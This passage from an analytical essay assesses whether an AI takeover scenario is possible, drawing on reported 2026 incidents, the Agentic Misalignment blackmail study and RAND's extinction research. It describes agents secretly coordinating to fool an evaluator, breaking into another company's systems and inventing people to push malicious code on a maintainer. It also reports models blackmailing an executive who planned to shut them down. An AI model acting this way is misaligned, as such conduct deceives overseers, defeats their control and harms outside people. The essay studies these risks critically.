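Van Fraassen's worry about unconsidered explanations does apply to actual cases, and this case has at least one further explanation. According to OpenAI, agents had already built an unauthorised message board in May, during training. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI took the affected service offline and blocked some of the ways agents had misused it. On 8 July agents found another way to exchange messages. As in the imagined tests, finding a new route suggests a goal rather than a habit. But the agents that did so had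 been trained while the first message board existed, so they may have learned to look for one. They might have looked for a message board out of habit, and used it as they did because they wanted to pass the test. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

Even if the investigators are right, the goal they found was modest. OpenAI wanted the agents to pass the test, but not dishonestly. The scenario requires a system with a lasting goal that its makers do not want at all. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". A reader replied that the explanation may be simpler, because a system trying very hard to finish a task will find it useful to communicate, hide information and influence whoever evaluates it. The attack could be a warning shot even if this simpler explanation is correct.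 A system can break into a company without strange desires, but showing that it would form a lasting goal of its own requires more evidence than this incident provides.

### Deceiving a real person

The second incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, AISI counted a total of 19 unauthorised actions by agents against real people or organisations on the internet.

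| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

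This incident supports the second step less well than the attack on Hugging Face does. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone, so the agent did something nobody wanted without breaking an explicit rule. The setting also encouraged bad behaviour, because in a number of runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look unsolvable by legitimate means. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so tasks that look impossible cannot be the whole explanation. This is relevant to the Hugging Face case too.

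AISI cannot say when the agent treated its surroundings as real and when it treated them as part of a fictional test. This uncertainty matters for the first step, because an agent that thought it was playing a villain in a game may have had no unintended goal outside the game. The agent's actions still show what such a system can do, because a maintainer who receives messages from a nonexistent person is being deceived whether or not the agent believes the situation is real.

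AISI concludes that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new". The table gives a rate of about 21 per cent for Mythos 5, but this is not a reason to expect the same rate elsewhere. According to AISI, most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by one agent, in conditions that ordinary users do not encounter.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Before these incidents, people who wanted evidence for the first two steps relied mostly on contrived tests. The best known, *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling email at an invented company. In one version, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. that day and that he was having an affair. The model could send messages without approval, so it could threaten to expose him.

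Many of the models resorted to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. When the researchers added instructions forbidding this, the rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent in one comparison. In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a room without enough oxygen, and most of the models at least sometimes cancelled the emergency call that would have saved him. Anthropic described this version as extremely contrived and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

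Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) criticised research of this kind in *Lessons from a Chimp*, comparing it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first thought his chimpanzee Nim was forming sentences, but when he studied the videotapes, he saw that Nim was often repeating signs his teachers had just made. Summerfield and colleagues see similar dangers in research on scheming AI, where researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often leave out control conditions, and describe models in words such as "wants" and "pretends" that may assume what they hope to show. These researchers also lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and many of them already share a worry about the risk.

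The objection about control conditions applies to some studies, but Anthropic's researchers also ran versions in which nobody threatened to replace the model and its goal did not conflict with the company's. None of the 16 models misbehaved in those versions. So the misbehavior depended on the conflict or the threat, not on a general inclination to blackmail anyone whose secrets the models came across.

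Terrace's discovery raises the harder question of whether the models were following cues. The emails put the affair and the shutdown next to each other, and the researchers acknowledged that this could have made blackmail look like the expected next move. They also have some evidence against this explanation. When they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being evaluated. If the model had been acting out a story for the researchers, one might have expected the opposite. However, the runs were not assigned to these two groups at random, so whatever led the model to say the situation was real may also have led it to blackmail.

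A defender of contrived tests can also reply that a possibility claim does not require typical conditions. Engineers learn what a car can do by driving it into a concrete wall, although few drivers will ever hit one squarely. This is a good reply about the model's behaviour, since a model did write those threats. But the researchers stipulated the executive, his fear and his decision, so the study shows nothing about whether blackmail by an AI system would work.

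Since July 2026, the argument over whether the tests are contrived has mattered less. OpenAI did not set out to tempt its agents into attacking another company, and the maintainer whom the AISI agent tried to deceive was a real person. Summerfield's own institute, AISI, now describes goal-directed deception as something that "until recently, had been largely theoretical". His warning about describing AI in mental terms still applies to how people interpret these incidents. People can easily forget that someone selected an agent's messages from tens of thousands, especially when the messages are striking.

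### Whether anyone could lose control for good

So far, people have stopped the systems they tried to stop, whereas the scenario involves a system that nobody can stop. AISI ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alarm. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI began to contain them on 20 July.

OpenAI was slow, however. For more than three weeks, people had the means to stop the agents but either did not see the need or did not know what was going on. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the affected service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed such tests on 7 July, a day before agents reached the internet again. It did not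 notice the suspicious activity that led it to discover the attack until 19 July.

These events support the claim that an AI system could go on for weeks *without anyone stopping it*, which is different from the claim in the scenario. A defender of the scenario might argue that the system does not have to be invincible, because people may notice it too late. But at OpenAI, ending the agents' runs still worked after three weeks, so she would need to describe something the system could do before it was switched off that would persist afterward.

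The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The report judges that current systems lack the capabilities for this but are improving in relevant areas, such as working for long periods without help, and says that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. It came out five months before the attack on Hugging Face, so its assessment covers older systems. The attack was not a loss of control by the report's definition, because everyone could see how to regain control once they knew what was happening.

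The report also notes that models have become better at telling a test from real use, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. For the fourth step, this means a company might miss a dangerous ability before deploying a system.

A record of successful containment is some evidence about what would happen next time, but less than it may seem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Suppose, as seems safe, that none of these led to lasting control. If each had the same independent chance *p* of doing so, the chance of seeing no such case would be

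(1 − *p*)^44,

which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 6.6 per cent. So even on these generous assumptions, the record could not exclude a chance of several per cent per incident. And the assumptions are too generous, because future systems will differ from the ones that people have contained.

This evidence shows only that past containment has not refuted the claim that a system could keep control. It does not support the claim, so the fourth step remains a stipulation.

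### RAND's study of extinction

The last step is harm to humanity at large, with extinction as the extreme case. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to.

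This is a sensible way to study a possibility claim, because a single good scenario would refute the hypothesis. Failing to find one would prove less, since the three researchers might have overlooked one. The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis rather easy to defend, because almost any scenario about future technology leaves some doubt.

The team examined three means of destruction. It concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not cause human extinction, even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and too widely scattered for the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed to kill them all.

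Disease was a more serious threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A pathogen would have to kill 99.9999 per cent of 8 billion people to leave only 8,000. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be almost 100 per cent lethal. But some communities would isolate themselves when they saw what was happening, and the AI system would have to reach them too.

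The third means was changing the climate. The team found that warming from carbon dioxide would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But factories could in principle make enough of other, much more powerful greenhouse gases to leave the Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, the RAND report calls this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but also says it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing such warming.

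The calculation about gases supports the claim that somebody with enough factories and time could make the planet uninhabitable. It doesn't support any claim about AI in particular until someone explains how an AI system would run the factories and hide what they were making. Hansson's test of alternative causes raises the same difficulty, since a human government could presumably make the gases too.

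Scientific American also lists four conditions that the team considers necessary. An AI system would have to adopt extinction as an objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help it and conceal what it was doing, and keep going after the people who maintained it had died. The incidents of 2026 include a partial instance of only one of these, when the AISI agent tried and failed to persuade a person to help it.

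Critics of the study think it makes extinction look too hard. In an online discussion of a reply by the Existential Risk Observatory, one writer argues that a system that had already taken permanent control would not need to hurry. It could make some people act against others, as human rulers have done, and if one plan failed it could try another. This is a good objection to RAND's finding that survivors would be hard to reach, because a community that could hide from an epidemic for some years might not be able to hide from a permanent ruler. However, the writer assumes lasting control, so the argument makes the fifth step easier by relying entirely on the fourth.

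Harm to humanity at large can also fall far short of extinction, and RAND deliberately excluded such harm from its study. Vermeer says that a nuclear war started by AI would be cataclysmic even though some people would survive. So the study's finding that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors does not rule out a catastrophe caused by AI.

### Joining the steps

Steps that are possible individually may not be possible together. The attack on Hugging Face shows that the first three steps are possible together, because the same agents pursued an unintended aim, ignored their instructions and broke into another company's systems within a few days. But it establishes only a modest version of the sequence, since the agents' aim was a passing score and the victim was a software company.

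Adding the fourth step to this chain is harder than it looks. The investigators inferred a goal tied to a task that would end. An agent whose goal is to pass a test has no obvious use for a power grid once somebody has marked it. To get lasting control, the scenario's defender has to replace this goal with one that lasts, but then the incident no longer supports her first step in the form she needs.

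She could point to some evidence of persistence. Agents whose runs were about to end passed on what they had learned. Some took risks that were likely to make them fail their own task, because other agents would benefit. After 13 July, a later group found the message board and adopted methods that earlier agents had developed. So a collective effort can outlast the agents that began it, even if no single agent has a long-term goal. But this effort, too, aimed to deceive a scorer, and it ran on OpenAI's computers, which OpenAI could switch off.

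Acting on a large scale also makes it harder to stay hidden. Together, the agents achieved things that probably none of them could have achieved alone, but their traffic crashed a service and set off alarms. At AISI, an agent was discovered because it used a network that hides where traffic comes from. A system that seized a grid would need to do a great deal without anyone noticing, whereas the activity of these agents drew attention. More capable systems might be harder to detect, but that is an assumption, and nobody has yet supported it with a case in which an agent achieved as much as these did and left no trace.

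People could study the fourth step without waiting for a catastrophe. Engineers could build a replica of a grid's control system, let an AI agent take it over, and have experienced operators try to regain control, using manual switches as they would in reality. If the operators always won, the scenario would need a new explanation of why nobody can stop the system. If they sometimes lost, the fourth step would have support from a contrived test, and people could argue about how closely the replica resembled a real grid.
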